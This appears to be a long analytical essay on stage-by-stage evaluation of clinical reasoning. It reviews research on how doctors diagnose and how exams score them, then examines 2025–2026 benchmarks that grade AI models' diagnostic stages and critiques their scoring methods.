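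*Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) explains that a hypothesis guides the search because it predicts what else the doctor should find if it is true. A doctor who suspects an embolism will ask about recent operations and look at the woman's legs. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will ask about phlegm, listen to her chest and perhaps never see the calf. A reviewer using the eight stages would record the unexamined calf as a failure to gather findings. But the doctor didn't look because embolism wasn't on the list of candidates, which the scheme places two stages after gathering findings.

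*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* cites evidence that family doctors may miss cancers they don't consider early on. Physiotherapists form hypotheses quickly. In *Use of the International IFOMPT Cervical Framework to inform clinical reasoning*, postgraduate students thought aloud about patients with neck problems. They generated an average of 4.5 hypotheses per case, 77% of them early in the patient's history. They were using a guide to the warning signs of blood-vessel disease, which probably prompted some of these hypotheses.

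Experts do gather some information first. The physicians in *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* always began with exploratory questions, mostly not aimed at a particular diagnosis. Physicians in the same specialty asked much the same questions. A paediatrician explained that these questions gave her work a direction, and that without them she would have to start with questions that probably led nowhere. So there may well be a short stage of purely gathering information, which ends when the physician finds the first telling clue.

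The students also formed hypotheses early, so this alone does not make someone an expert. Norman reports that experts' hypotheses were better, but not more numerous or quicker. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) reports that Elstein's team had expected experts to be more skilled at the procedure itself, but had to conclude that knowledge of the particular field made the difference. Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003) found something similar in *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*, where they presented cases in four successive parts: history, physical examination, laboratory data and additional findings. They expected experts to concentrate on different parts than less specialised doctors did, but the main difference was that experts processed the parts faster and more accurately.

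McMaster's medical school tried to teach the procedure anyway. Howard Barrows, a neurologist there, argued that schools could teach and test clinical reasoning as a skill in its own right. His list of things to test was close to the eight stages and included perceiving data, formulating the problem, generating hypotheses and choosing a line of inquiry. According to Servant-Miklos, the school rebuilt its curriculum along these lines from 1977 and abandoned the approach in 1993 after many students failed the national medical exam. The failures fit the research, in which good and bad diagnosticians followed the same steps, but they don't prove that teaching the procedure was useless, since the new curriculum had also cut back on biology. A reviewer learns very little from confirming that a doctor listed possible diagnoses, and needs medical knowledge to judge whether the list was good.

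### Processes that overlap

Sternberg's additive-factors method assumes that a person finishes recognising a digit before starting to choose a key. In McClelland's cascade model of 1979, all processes run continuously, and each passes on results as they become available.

A simplified version with two processes and invented figures shows what this means. Let *a* be the person's progress in recognising the digit and *b* the progress in choosing the key, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with time *t* in milliseconds:

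*da/dt* = (1 − *a*) / 100

*db/dt* = (*a* − *b*) / 200

Recognition moves towards 1, quickly at first, then more slowly. The choice of key moves towards the current level of recognition. The person presses the key when *b* reaches 0.6.

After 100 milliseconds, *a* is 0.63 and *b* is 0.15. The person presses the key after 298 milliseconds, when *a* is 0.95. Recognition is still incomplete then, so there is no moment when one process ends and the other begins. The table shows what happens when the experimenter makes each process take 50% longer.

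| Condition | Time to press the key, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Both processes at normal speed | 298 |
| Recognition slower (150 instead of 100) | 353 |
| Choice slower (300 instead of 200) | 389 |
| Both slower | 447 |

Slowing recognition adds 55 milliseconds and slowing the choice adds 91. If the two delays added up, the total time with both slowed would be 444 milliseconds. It is 441. No experimenter would notice the difference, and most would conclude that the person had worked in two successive stages.

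McClelland also found that two difficulties tend to interact when both slow the same process, as they would if the stages ran one after another. The additive-factors method can therefore still show that two processes are distinct. This partly supports stepwise evaluation, because two parts of a judgement can fail separately even if they overlap in time. But the earlier part may never have produced a finished result for an evaluator to inspect, because the later part was using its unfinished result all along.

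The model describes events that take a fraction of a second, so it applies to diagnosis only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since a doctor's suspicion of an embolism can grow while a patient is still describing her operation. An evaluator who requires a complete list of findings before any mention of a diagnosis creates the boundary between those two stages.

### Recognising a case whole

It might be possible to separate processes even if they overlap. Recognition is harder to divide into stages. Elstein and Schwarz write that experts in familiar situations often don't test hypotheses explicitly. Instead, the experts seem to match the patient to earlier patients or to a general picture of the disease.

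Norman's research group used electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to test how earlier patients influence diagnosis. Half the hospital residents saw a tracing of one kind of heart attack attributed to a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw it attributed to an 80-year-old woman. Later, everyone saw a tracing of a different condition, a block in the heart's electrical pathways, attributed to a 55-year-old banker. Across the test cases, accuracy was 46% when the patient's description didn't match the misleading earlier example and 23% when it did.

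A patient's job is irrelevant to reading an electrocardiogram. Norman takes the result to suggest that the residents could not reflect on what was influencing them. If so, their written reasons would presumably have discussed the shape of the tracing and left out the banker. A reviewer would mark an error of interpretation and recommend more practice with electrocardiograms, but could not find out what went wrong. The researchers deliberately made the tracings ambiguous, so the effect is probably smaller with clear ones. Resemblance to an earlier case also helps more often than it hurts. In similar experiments on skin disease, it improved residents' accuracy by about 40%.

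Outside medicine, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s about decisions they had made at fires. Most said that they had not compared options. They recognised the type of situation, thought of an action that suited it, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. His evidence is people's memories of their own thinking, so it deserves some caution. But if he is right, a reviewer who asks a commander which alternatives she considered may well get a list, even though she considered none at the time.

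None of this shows that recognition is the better method. In one study that Norman reviews, diagnoses by pattern recognition were about ten times as likely to succeed as those by hypothesis testing, but that may be because people recognise the cases they find easy. When researchers told medical students how to approach pictures of skin disease, those told to go by overall appearance were as accurate as those told to identify each feature first. In a later experiment, a group that began with recognition and then checked the features systematically did about 10% better.

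### Remembering less of the case

Reviewers tend to give credit for detail, so a written case that mentions fifteen findings looks more careful than one that mentions six. That impression can be misleading when a person wrote the case.

In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) asked people at different levels of medical training to study a case and then write down what they remembered. The intermediate group remembered more than both the novices and the experts. This "intermediate effect" disappeared when the researchers cut the study time.

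In *How expertise develops in medicine*, Schmidt (2007) attributes it to how students read. They don't yet see which symptoms belong together, so they take each one separately and try to connect it to the biology they have learned. This is slow and error-prone, but if they have enough time, it leaves them with a lot of detail. In Schmidt and Boshuizen's account, experts use "encapsulated" knowledge, in which a single concept stands in for a long chain of biological steps. An expert can think "clot after surgery" without going through how immobility slows the blood in the leg.

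The intermediate effect isn't fully dependable. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) reports a close repetition of the experiment with internists and second-, fourth- and sixth-year medical students, who studied four cases for between thirty seconds and three minutes each. Diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise, but the effect did not appear. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) did find it in dentistry, where fifth-year students recalled more than both younger students and experts, though more experienced participants diagnosed more accurately.

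An expert who leaves out a detail hasn't necessarily missed it. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case* (Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues, 2005), experts remembered more of a case when they were told to elaborate on it, while novices and intermediates did not. In some fields, though, more skilled people do recall more detail. Kidney doctors have to work out complicated relations among laboratory values, and Norman cites studies in which the more expert doctors remembered more of those values. The number of findings in a case summary may therefore indicate skill in one specialty but not in another.

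### When examiners scored the process

Medical exams were the largest practical trial of these ideas. In the 1970s, many examiners used patient management problems. The candidate read a short description of a patient and chose actions from a list, such as questions to ask and tests to order. The examiners scored each choice.

Thampy, Willert and Ramani (2019), in *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, give several reasons why the format declined. Experts often disagreed about the right choices, a candidate's score on one case poorly predicted their score on the next, and experienced clinicians did not always outscore juniors. Min Simpkins, Koch and colleagues (2019), in *A developmental assessment of clinical reasoning in preclinical medical education*, go further and report that experienced physicians did worse than medical students on some cases or items.

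Suppose a marking scheme lists twenty reasonable actions for a breathless patient, each worth one point. A student asks about pets, childhood asthma and foreign travel, examines everything, orders a dozen tests and scores sixteen. An experienced doctor hears about a knee operation, looks at the patient's calf, orders a CT scan and scores three. Both diagnose a pulmonary embolism, but the doctor does so an hour earlier. The scheme treats every omission as a fault because the examiner can't tell whether the doctor forgot a question or no longer needed the answer.

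Examiners could also deduct points for wasteful actions, but then a careful doctor may lose points for ruling out a rare danger. Computer-based virtual patients have the same difficulty. *Advancing clinical reasoning in virtual patients* (Hege, Kononowicz and colleagues, 2018) found that such programs typically reward either long, deliberate work or a quick solution.

Changing the scoring formula seems to have made little difference. *Strategies in comparison of methods for scoring patient management problems* compared nine ways of scoring sixteen problems from a certifying exam taken by 4,590 first-time candidates, including separate scores for efficiency, data gathering and therapy. All nine correlated highly with one another and with the candidates' scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*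 (Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, 1985) also compared the two formats. Thampy and colleagues cite it for the view that patient management problems probably tested only knowledge.

This is arguably a worse result for stepwise evaluation than the penalty on experts. An exam board could give candidates separate scores for "data gathering" and "therapy" that measure much the same thing. Even if the scores correlate highly across thousands of people, some individuals may still be weak at only one stage, but the board would need to show that it can identify them.

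Clinical exams with actors replaced much of this. Candidates rotate through rooms, called stations, and an examiner scores them in each. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared two ways of scoring. Fourteen senior medical students, fourteen family practice residents and fourteen family physicians each conducted two fifteen-minute interviews with actors. Examiners marked each interview on a yes-or-no checklist and gave it a global rating for overall quality. The family physicians scored highest on the global ratings and lowest on the checklists.

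The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. The global ratings rose with experience, but some of that rise may have reflected a confident manner. A follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), went back to video of such interviews, on the grounds that examiners can't measure expert interviewing until they know how it differs from a beginner's.

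Later research has been more favorable to checklists. When internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years took exams with 27 stations in total, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. Ratings alone rose at only one. But these residents were all still in training, when doctors are probably becoming more thorough. Hodges and colleagues found the reversal among doctors who had finished training.

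### One case says little about the next

Another discovery from the 1970s was that doing well on one case barely predicts doing well on another. Elstein called this "content specificity", and researchers also call it case specificity. Norman puts the typical correlation at 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula from test theory gives the consequences. If scores on any two cases correlate at *r*, the average score over *n* cases has a reliability of

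*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between candidates' average scores on these cases and their averages on another set of equal size. To reach 0.8, a common target, an exam needs 10 cases if *r* is 0.3, 16 if it is 0.2 and 36 if it is 0.1. Thampy and colleagues describe a computer-based test of diagnostic reasoning that needs an estimated 15 cases, and three hours, for a reliability of 0.7. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.13, which is within the range above.

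Norman concludes that examiners should count right answers on many short problems rather than scrutinise how candidates reason through one or two long ones. This is hard to dispute for ranking or licensing doctors, because an examiner who spends an hour on one patient learns mostly how the candidate handles that patient. But a count of right answers doesn't show why a system mistook an embolism for pneumonia, so Norman's argument is much weaker against stepwise evaluation as a way of finding faults.

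An AI system can also work through thousands of cases, so case specificity is a far smaller obstacle than it is for people. The correlations might differ for AI systems too. Still, an evaluator who has read only five of a system's diagnoses should hesitate to call it "weak at interpretation".

### Which objections have an answer

A reviewer can check what a stage produced without knowing when it happened, which is a good answer to the objection about order. For example, the reviewer can see whether embolism is on the doctor's list regardless of when she thought of it. Checking the output also solves most of the problems caused by overlapping processes, as long as the doctor writes the list down at some point.

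Research on nurses shows that reasoning can have recognisable parts without a fixed order. For *Registered nurses' clinical reasoning in home-based care*, Flyum, Pavedahl and colleagues (2026) observed nineteen Norwegian nurses on home visits and asked them straight afterwards to explain their thinking. The researchers classified each statement as observing, verifying, evaluating, connecting, concluding or planning. Observation and evaluation recurred together throughout, often with planning in complex or risky situations, and the reasoning was not strictly linear. However, each statement could receive only one label. When one nurse noticed a rattle in a patient's breathing and added that it was "more than usual", the researchers coded the rattle as observation and the comparison as evaluation. She may have heard the rattle as abnormal from the start, but the coding rules could not record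 a single thought as both observation and evaluation.

Checking products works less well for the choice of questions and tests, because whether a question is sensible depends on what the doctor already suspects. It also can't reveal causes like the 55-year-old banker.

Examiners developed a different remedy for the penalty on experts. In a key-features problem, they score only the decisions that matter most for the case. For the woman with the swollen calf, these might be suspecting an embolism, ordering the scan and not sending her home with antibiotics. The experienced doctor in the invented exam would get full marks, and the student would get nothing extra for asking about pets. According to Thampy and colleagues, scores on key-features problems predict later performance. Script concordance questions, in which examinees judge how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, also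 avoid rewarding thoroughness.

Checklist design has moved in the same direction. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), four clinicians took checklists of about twenty items for each of six cases and picked the items that help distinguish the competing diagnoses. The researchers scored 155 final-year medical students on both the full and the shortened lists, and the evidence favoured the shortened ones. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, note that modern checklists often give more weight to important items, and that critics sometimes overlook this.

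Examiners build key-features problems around critical decisions that human candidates tend to get wrong. These problems may therefore have no item that tests for an error an AI system makes, just as taxonomies of doctors' errors may have no category for it.

The hardest objection to answer is that experts recognise the answer rather than reasoning in stages. The usual reply, which Elstein and Schwarz make, is that clinicians recognise easy cases and work systematically through difficult ones. Norman cites an experiment with very difficult kidney cases in which specialists drew on basic science far more than novices did, and were much more successful. This reply covers only difficult cases, but those involve stepwise reasoning that can be examined, and they are also the cases where a second opinion is worth the most.

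But Elstein and Schwarz add that a case is easy or difficult only for a particular clinician, depending on what she knows. A lung specialist may recognise the woman's embolism immediately, while a new resident works through the case step by step. An evaluator therefore can't tell which cases call for stepwise reasoning just by reading them. It is even harder to pick such cases for AI systems because, as results from the Spanish entrance exams showed, the questions that people find difficult are only loosely related to the ones that models get wrong.

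## How are AI systems scored stage by stage?

Most evaluators avoid this difficulty by putting every case through the same stages and marking what the system produces at each one. Two studies from 2026 that did this in detail found that AI systems were worse at listing the possible diagnoses than at settling on one after the test results had arrived. The size of the gap is hard to judge because it depends on the marking. Models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses in one study, but earned about 82% of the marks for the same task in the other.

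### Five stages and 21 models

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 teaching cases. The oldest models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, came out in 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, in the second half of 2025.

The cases come from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and each is presented in parts. The model reads about the patient and answers questions about the possible diagnoses, then about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. A fifth group of questions is miscellaneous. A question can have several right answers, and the reader is supposed to select all of them. Medical students matched what each model wrote to the manual's options. Each model worked through each case three times.

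The models could see their earlier answers, but those answers did not change how the case unfolded. If the woman with the swollen calf were one of the patients, a model that left embolism off its list would still learn what the CT scan showed. A poor list therefore did not necessarily prevent a correct diagnosis later. In a hospital it might, because doctors order the scan only if they suspect a clot.

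Failure rates were highest for the possible diagnoses, often above 80%, and lowest for the final diagnosis, which the models usually got right. Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them, while language models settle on a single answer too early. No doctors took the test, so this comparison doesn't come from the study's data.

### What counts as a failure

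A model passes a question only if it names every right option and no wrong ones. This standard is demanding when there are many options. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The model fails about 65% of such questions, although it makes only one mistake per question on average.

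| Options in the question | Full credit if the model judges 90% of options correctly | Full credit if it judges 85% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 61% |
| 5 | 59% | 44% |
| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 15 | 21% | 9% |

A model that judges 85% of options correctly will fail 80% of ten-option questions but only 39% of three-option ones. Mistakes probably cluster in the hard questions, which would make perfect answers somewhat more common than the table suggests. Even so, a stage with longer lists of options will look weaker than one with shorter lists when the model is equally good at both. Questions about possible diagnoses presumably have more correct options than questions about the final diagnosis, so some of the gap between the two stages probably comes from the format.

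Listing possible diagnoses was the models' weakest stage even on a more lenient measure, so the format doesn't fully explain the result. Rao and colleagues also report accuracy, which seems to give credit for partly correct answers. Accuracy on the possible diagnoses was 8 percentage points lower than on the questions about tests, and accuracy on the final diagnosis was 13 points higher. If accuracy gave no partial credit, a stage with an 80% failure rate would have an accuracy of 20%, and the gap between the possible and final diagnoses would be far wider than 21 points. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, so accuracy on the possible diagnoses was probably above 70%. These figures suggest that the models got most of a list right but seldom all of it, which is a milder fault than "failed 80% of the time" implies.

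The failure rate also cannot show that models settle too early. Suppose the right options for the breathless woman are embolism, pneumonia and heart failure. A model that selects only pneumonia fails the question, and so does a model that selects all three and adds bronchitis, but only the first has settled too early. To tell these errors apart, an evaluator would have to count omissions and additions separately.

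The researchers also left reasoning off wherever it was optional, because they wanted to compare the base models. The results may therefore understate what a doctor would get from the same model with reasoning on. Rao and colleagues found that the 11 models that developers had optimised for reasoning scored higher than the other ten on a combined measure, 0.76 to 0.67. However, the first group contained most of the newest models, so general progress could account for part of the difference. At least two of the 11, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, have a reasoning mode that the user switches on, and the researchers presumably tested them without it.

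### One number for five stages

The combined score is the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, or PrIME-LLM. Rao and colleagues designed it to reward models that do well at every stage, which an ordinary average does not do. They draw five spokes from a central point, one per stage, mark the model's accuracy along each spoke, and join the marks to form a five-sided shape. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a model with perfect accuracy.

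The formula is simpler than the picture. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart, so two neighbouring accuracies *a* and *b* form a triangle with an area of ½ × *a* × *b* × sin 72°. The factor ½ × sin 72° appears in all five triangles and in the perfect shape too, so it cancels out. This leaves

PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

The score is the average product of neighbouring accuracies. If a model has the same accuracy *a* at every stage, its score is *a*².

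Overall accuracies lay between 0.81 and 0.90, while PrIME-LLM scores ran from about 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Rao and colleagues present this wider spread as an advantage, but most of the extra separation would appear even if every model were perfectly balanced, because squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, about as wide a spread. Squaring also increases the random error by about the same factor as the differences between models, so those differences are no more certain. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

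The score also depends on the order of the spokes. The three invented models in this table all have an average accuracy of 0.80.

| Invented model | Possible diagnoses | Tests | Final diagnosis | Treatment | Miscellaneous | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Weak at two neighbouring stages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
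| Weak at two separated stages | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The second model is badly unbalanced, yet scores slightly higher than the balanced one. The third is no more unbalanced than the second but loses five points because its weak stages are not next to each other. In the study, the two weakest stages were the possible diagnoses and the tests, which are adjacent in the published order. Real models' accuracies vary less between stages than those of these invented models, so reordering the spokes would probably change their scores only a little. Still, a score for balance shouldn't depend on the order of the spokes, and a hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

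### Nine steps in kidney disease

Specialists can give credit for a good answer that isn't in an answer key. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, 2026), four nephrologists (kidney specialists) marked the work of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in versions available in July 2025. The study used nine of ten difficult cases selected from 104 published reports, leaving out one for lack of permission.

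Each model completed nine tasks per case, which the study calls cognitive steps, although they are fixed stages of the task:

1. Summarise the patient's problem.
2. List three possible diagnoses.
3. Suggest further questions or examinations.
4. Plan the tests.
5. Interpret the results.
6. Update the diagnosis.
7. Propose a treatment.
8. Plan how to monitor it.
9. Say what to do if the patient doesn't improve or suddenly changes.

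The models received the test results before the fifth task, and the treatment and its outcome before the eighth. As in the study by Rao and colleagues, the case continued regardless of what the model had proposed.

Four nephrologists marked each answer 0 (incorrect), 1 (reasonable but suboptimal) or 2 (correct), without knowing which model had written it. The reported averages lie between 6 and 8, so the researchers apparently added the four marks, for a maximum of 8. The models did best at summarising the problem and updating the diagnosis, averaging 7.50 on both, and worst at listing possible diagnoses (6.56) and proposing a treatment (6.58).

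A score of 6.56 out of 8 means that the typical mark was closer to "correct" than to "reasonable but suboptimal". The contrast with the 80% failure rate comes partly from the marking method. A nephrologist can give one point for a sensible but incomplete list, which would count as a failure under all-or-nothing marking. The models and cases also differed, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the contrast is due to marking alone.

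The paper's discussion obscures an interesting result by describing the sixth task, on which the models scored high, as test interpretation. Its list of tasks puts interpretation fifth and updating the diagnosis sixth. So the models were weakest at drawing up a list of diagnoses, but revising that list was among their strongest tasks. The most likely explanation is that they had much more information by then. If so, their difficulty was with deciding what to consider when they had little evidence, as a doctor must when first seeing a breathless patient.

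Yano concludes that models "struggle heavily" with planning ahead. In one example, a patient with a kidney disorder suddenly developed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, and the models didn't adjust their treatment plans enough. That is a serious failure, but it is only one case, and the average mark for treatment was about 1.6 out of 2.

The nephrologists also disagreed a good deal. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the answers rather than differences between raters, was 0.36 for the four nephrologists' combined marks. Applying the test-theory formula that relates an exam's reliability to its number of cases gives about 0.12 for a single nephrologist and implies that a panel would need nearly thirty members to reach 0.8.

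Low agreement between raters matters less for a step's average than for a verdict on one answer, because the average pools 36 answers. The coefficient can also be low because nearly every answer was good, which leaves little variation for the raters to agree about. But the study can't support a claim such as "this model went wrong at step two with this patient", which stepwise evaluation is supposed to make possible.

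One of the reported figures must also be wrong. The paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 8.00 for interpreting test results, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If 8 is the maximum score, an average of 8 means every answer got full marks, so the standard deviation would have to be zero. The broad ranking of steps may well still hold, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

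### Comparing a model's route with an expert's

Another method starts from a record of how experts solved a case and counts how many of their steps appear in the model's answer. MedR-Bench, which Qiu, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying the reasoning abilities of LLMs on clinical cases* (2025), takes its reference steps from published case reports. It covers the choice of tests, the diagnosis and the treatment, and a language model scores the answers. The researchers tested early-2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1 and found that the steps they wrote were mostly accurate, but that they often left out important ones.

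Published reports contain only what the original doctors did. In one part of MedR-Bench, the model can ask for further examinations, and a simulator answers from the report. If the report has nothing relevant, the simulator replies that no information is available. A model that sensibly asked about the woman's calf, for example, would gain nothing if her doctors had never written about it. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, re-examined the released conversations of seven models on 957 cases. They point out that when a model stops asking depends on the model, the simulator's replies and the rules, which limit each conversation to five responses. An overall score combines the effects of all three.

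*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test that uses scans of the brain and spine, has more detailed reference routes. The model begins with the patient's history alone and requests one scan at a time in its own words. After each request, it gives four possible diagnoses with probabilities. At least two doctors per case labelled the available scans as essential, optional or unnecessary and put them in a preferred order. The main score for the route is

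essential scans that the model requested / all essential scans in the case

A separate score counts how often the model requested two scans in the order the doctors preferred.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 13 models on both. It requested 77% of the essential scans on average, but it had both a sufficiently correct diagnosis and all the essential scans in only 30.9% of cases. No other model did better, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.8%. Some correct answers were evidently guesses from the history or part of the evidence. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini got full credit for diagnosing caudal regression syndrome, a malformation of the lower spine, without obtaining the key MRI scans. The 30.9% figure gives no partial credit for scans, so a model that obtained three of four essential scans counts the same as one that obtained none.

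The more serious weakness of this method is that the expert's way to reach a diagnosis is seldom the only good one. Some patients with a suspected embolism can't safely have the dye needed for a CT scan of the lung arteries, so doctors may instead use a scan that compares the flow of air and blood through the lungs. If the reference lists the CT scan as essential, a model that requests the other scan loses the point, even though many specialists would approve of the decision.

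*DDx-TRACE* has a version of this problem. When a model requests a scan that the published case doesn't contain, the request counts as unmatched and the model receives nothing. Between 10% and 54% of the models' requests were unmatched, and the figure doesn't separate foolish requests from good ones that the original hospital didn't carry out. The researchers reduced the penalty for the order of requests by letting doctors rank two scans equally. They also left out 20 of the 211 cases because the doctors still disagreed about them after a senior colleague's review. Excluding them makes the marking fairer but removes the cases in which more than one route was most clearly defensible.

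The researchers then repeated the test in easier forms to find out what was limiting the models' performance. For a selection of models, the average diagnosis score was 0.39 out of 1 in the normal test. It rose only to 0.42 when they showed all the images at once, but to 0.58 when they attached experts' written descriptions of the images. The models seem to have had more trouble reading the scans than choosing them.

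### Changing a diagnosis as evidence arrives

A list of reference steps shows whether a model mentioned a finding, but not whether the model gave it the right weight. Examiners in medicine already test this with script concordance questions. Suppose the possible diagnoses for the breathless woman include embolism and pneumonia, and an ultrasound now shows a clot in her leg. The examinee rates how the clot changes the likelihood of each diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A sensible answer might be +2 for embolism and −1 for pneumonia.

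*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains questions of this kind based on the records of 194 emergency patients. The model receives each patient's evidence in several stages and rates three to five diagnoses as it goes. Two emergency physicians independently rated the same questions, and a third settled their disagreements.

The score is a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

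κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The penalty for disagreement grows with distance on the scale. If the doctors' rating is +2, a model rating of +1 incurs a quarter of the penalty of a rating of −2. If the average penalty is 0.08 and the penalty expected by chance is 0.25, κ is 1 − 0.08/0.25, or 0.68.

That is about what the models achieved. In a 2026 revision of the study, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the eight models tested, at 0.691, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 lowest, at 0.538. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without its extended reasoning mode and 0.676 with it, so the advantage that Rao and colleagues found for reasoning models did not appear here. Longer reasoning may help less with this study's questions, which ask for a degree of belief, than with theirs, which had fixed answers from a textbook.

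A perfect score is not a realistic target, because the two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.766. GPT-5.2's rankings correlated at 0.634 with the rankings the two physicians agreed on, which suggests that it did somewhat worse than a second physician would.

These questions have an advantage over a reference route because they don't require the model to have asked for the ultrasound or to follow a set order of steps. But they supply both the evidence and the candidate diagnoses, so a system that would never have suggested embolism on its own can still get full marks for raising its likelihood.

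### One behaviour at a time

An evaluator can also score parts of a stage separately. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had doctors break each ideal answer into criteria that each describe a single behaviour. For a patient with fatty liver disease, one criterion might be noticing the abnormal liver enzymes and another might be calculating FIB-4, an index that estimates scarring of the liver. Criteria that contain a medical claim link to the guideline or textbook passage that supports it, so a doctor who disagrees with a mark can look up the reason for it.

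This avoids the difficulty with select-all questions, since a model that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria gets 90% of the points. The researchers fixed the questions and scoring rules on 1 May 2026, before testing any models. The benchmark covers newer models than the other stage-by-stage tests described here. Its ten systems include OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, along with two built for medicine, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence.

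All ten AI systems correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. They did far worse on 365 real laboratory reports, where nobody told them the clinical problem. The table shows their scores at six stages of that task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stage | Average of ten systems | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant information | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
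| Calculate an index or score | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Match the findings to published evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Apply the evidence to the patient | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommend what to do next | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
| Avoid listed critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

Every system scored higher at applying evidence than at matching it, even though a doctor has to find a rule before she can apply it. The difference comes mostly from the scoring criteria. To get the points for matching, a system had to state the rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline, but the instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case. A system could therefore use the right rule and lose the points for not citing it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the requirement because a citation lets a doctor check the advice. That is reasonable, but an engineer who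 took a matching score of 0.165 as a measure of medical knowledge would try to add knowledge that the system may already have.

The score for avoiding critical errors needs similar care because it measures whether an answer avoids particular mistakes, such as altering a laboratory value or misusing a threshold, and a vague answer can avoid them all.

Scoring by small criteria also repeats a problem from medical exams, where marking schemes rewarded thorough students over experienced doctors. Zhao and colleagues told two of the models to write concise, normal or detailed answers and found that longer answers scored higher. Scores rose by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters, a substantial increase given that overall scores on the laboratory reports ranged from 0.182 to 0.447. Some of the extra text presumably contained useful medical information. Adjusting for length did not change the ranking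 on these reports, so the effect matters more for the size of the scores than for the order of the systems.

### Scoring only the answer and the cost

An AI system can work in stages without being scored on each one. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a program that coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the program decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses throughout.

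The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They scored the final diagnosis and estimated the cost of the tests it ordered. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, against 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians. The physicians were generalists working alone, while a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists, so the gap is weak evidence of how the system compares with a specialist team.

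Unlike a reference route, this scoring method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which scans are essential or in what order a good doctor would request them. If MAI-DxO takes an unusual path to the right diagnosis, its only penalty is the price of the tests. Counting cost also discourages systems from ordering every test. A version of MAI-DxO tuned to save money still reached 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

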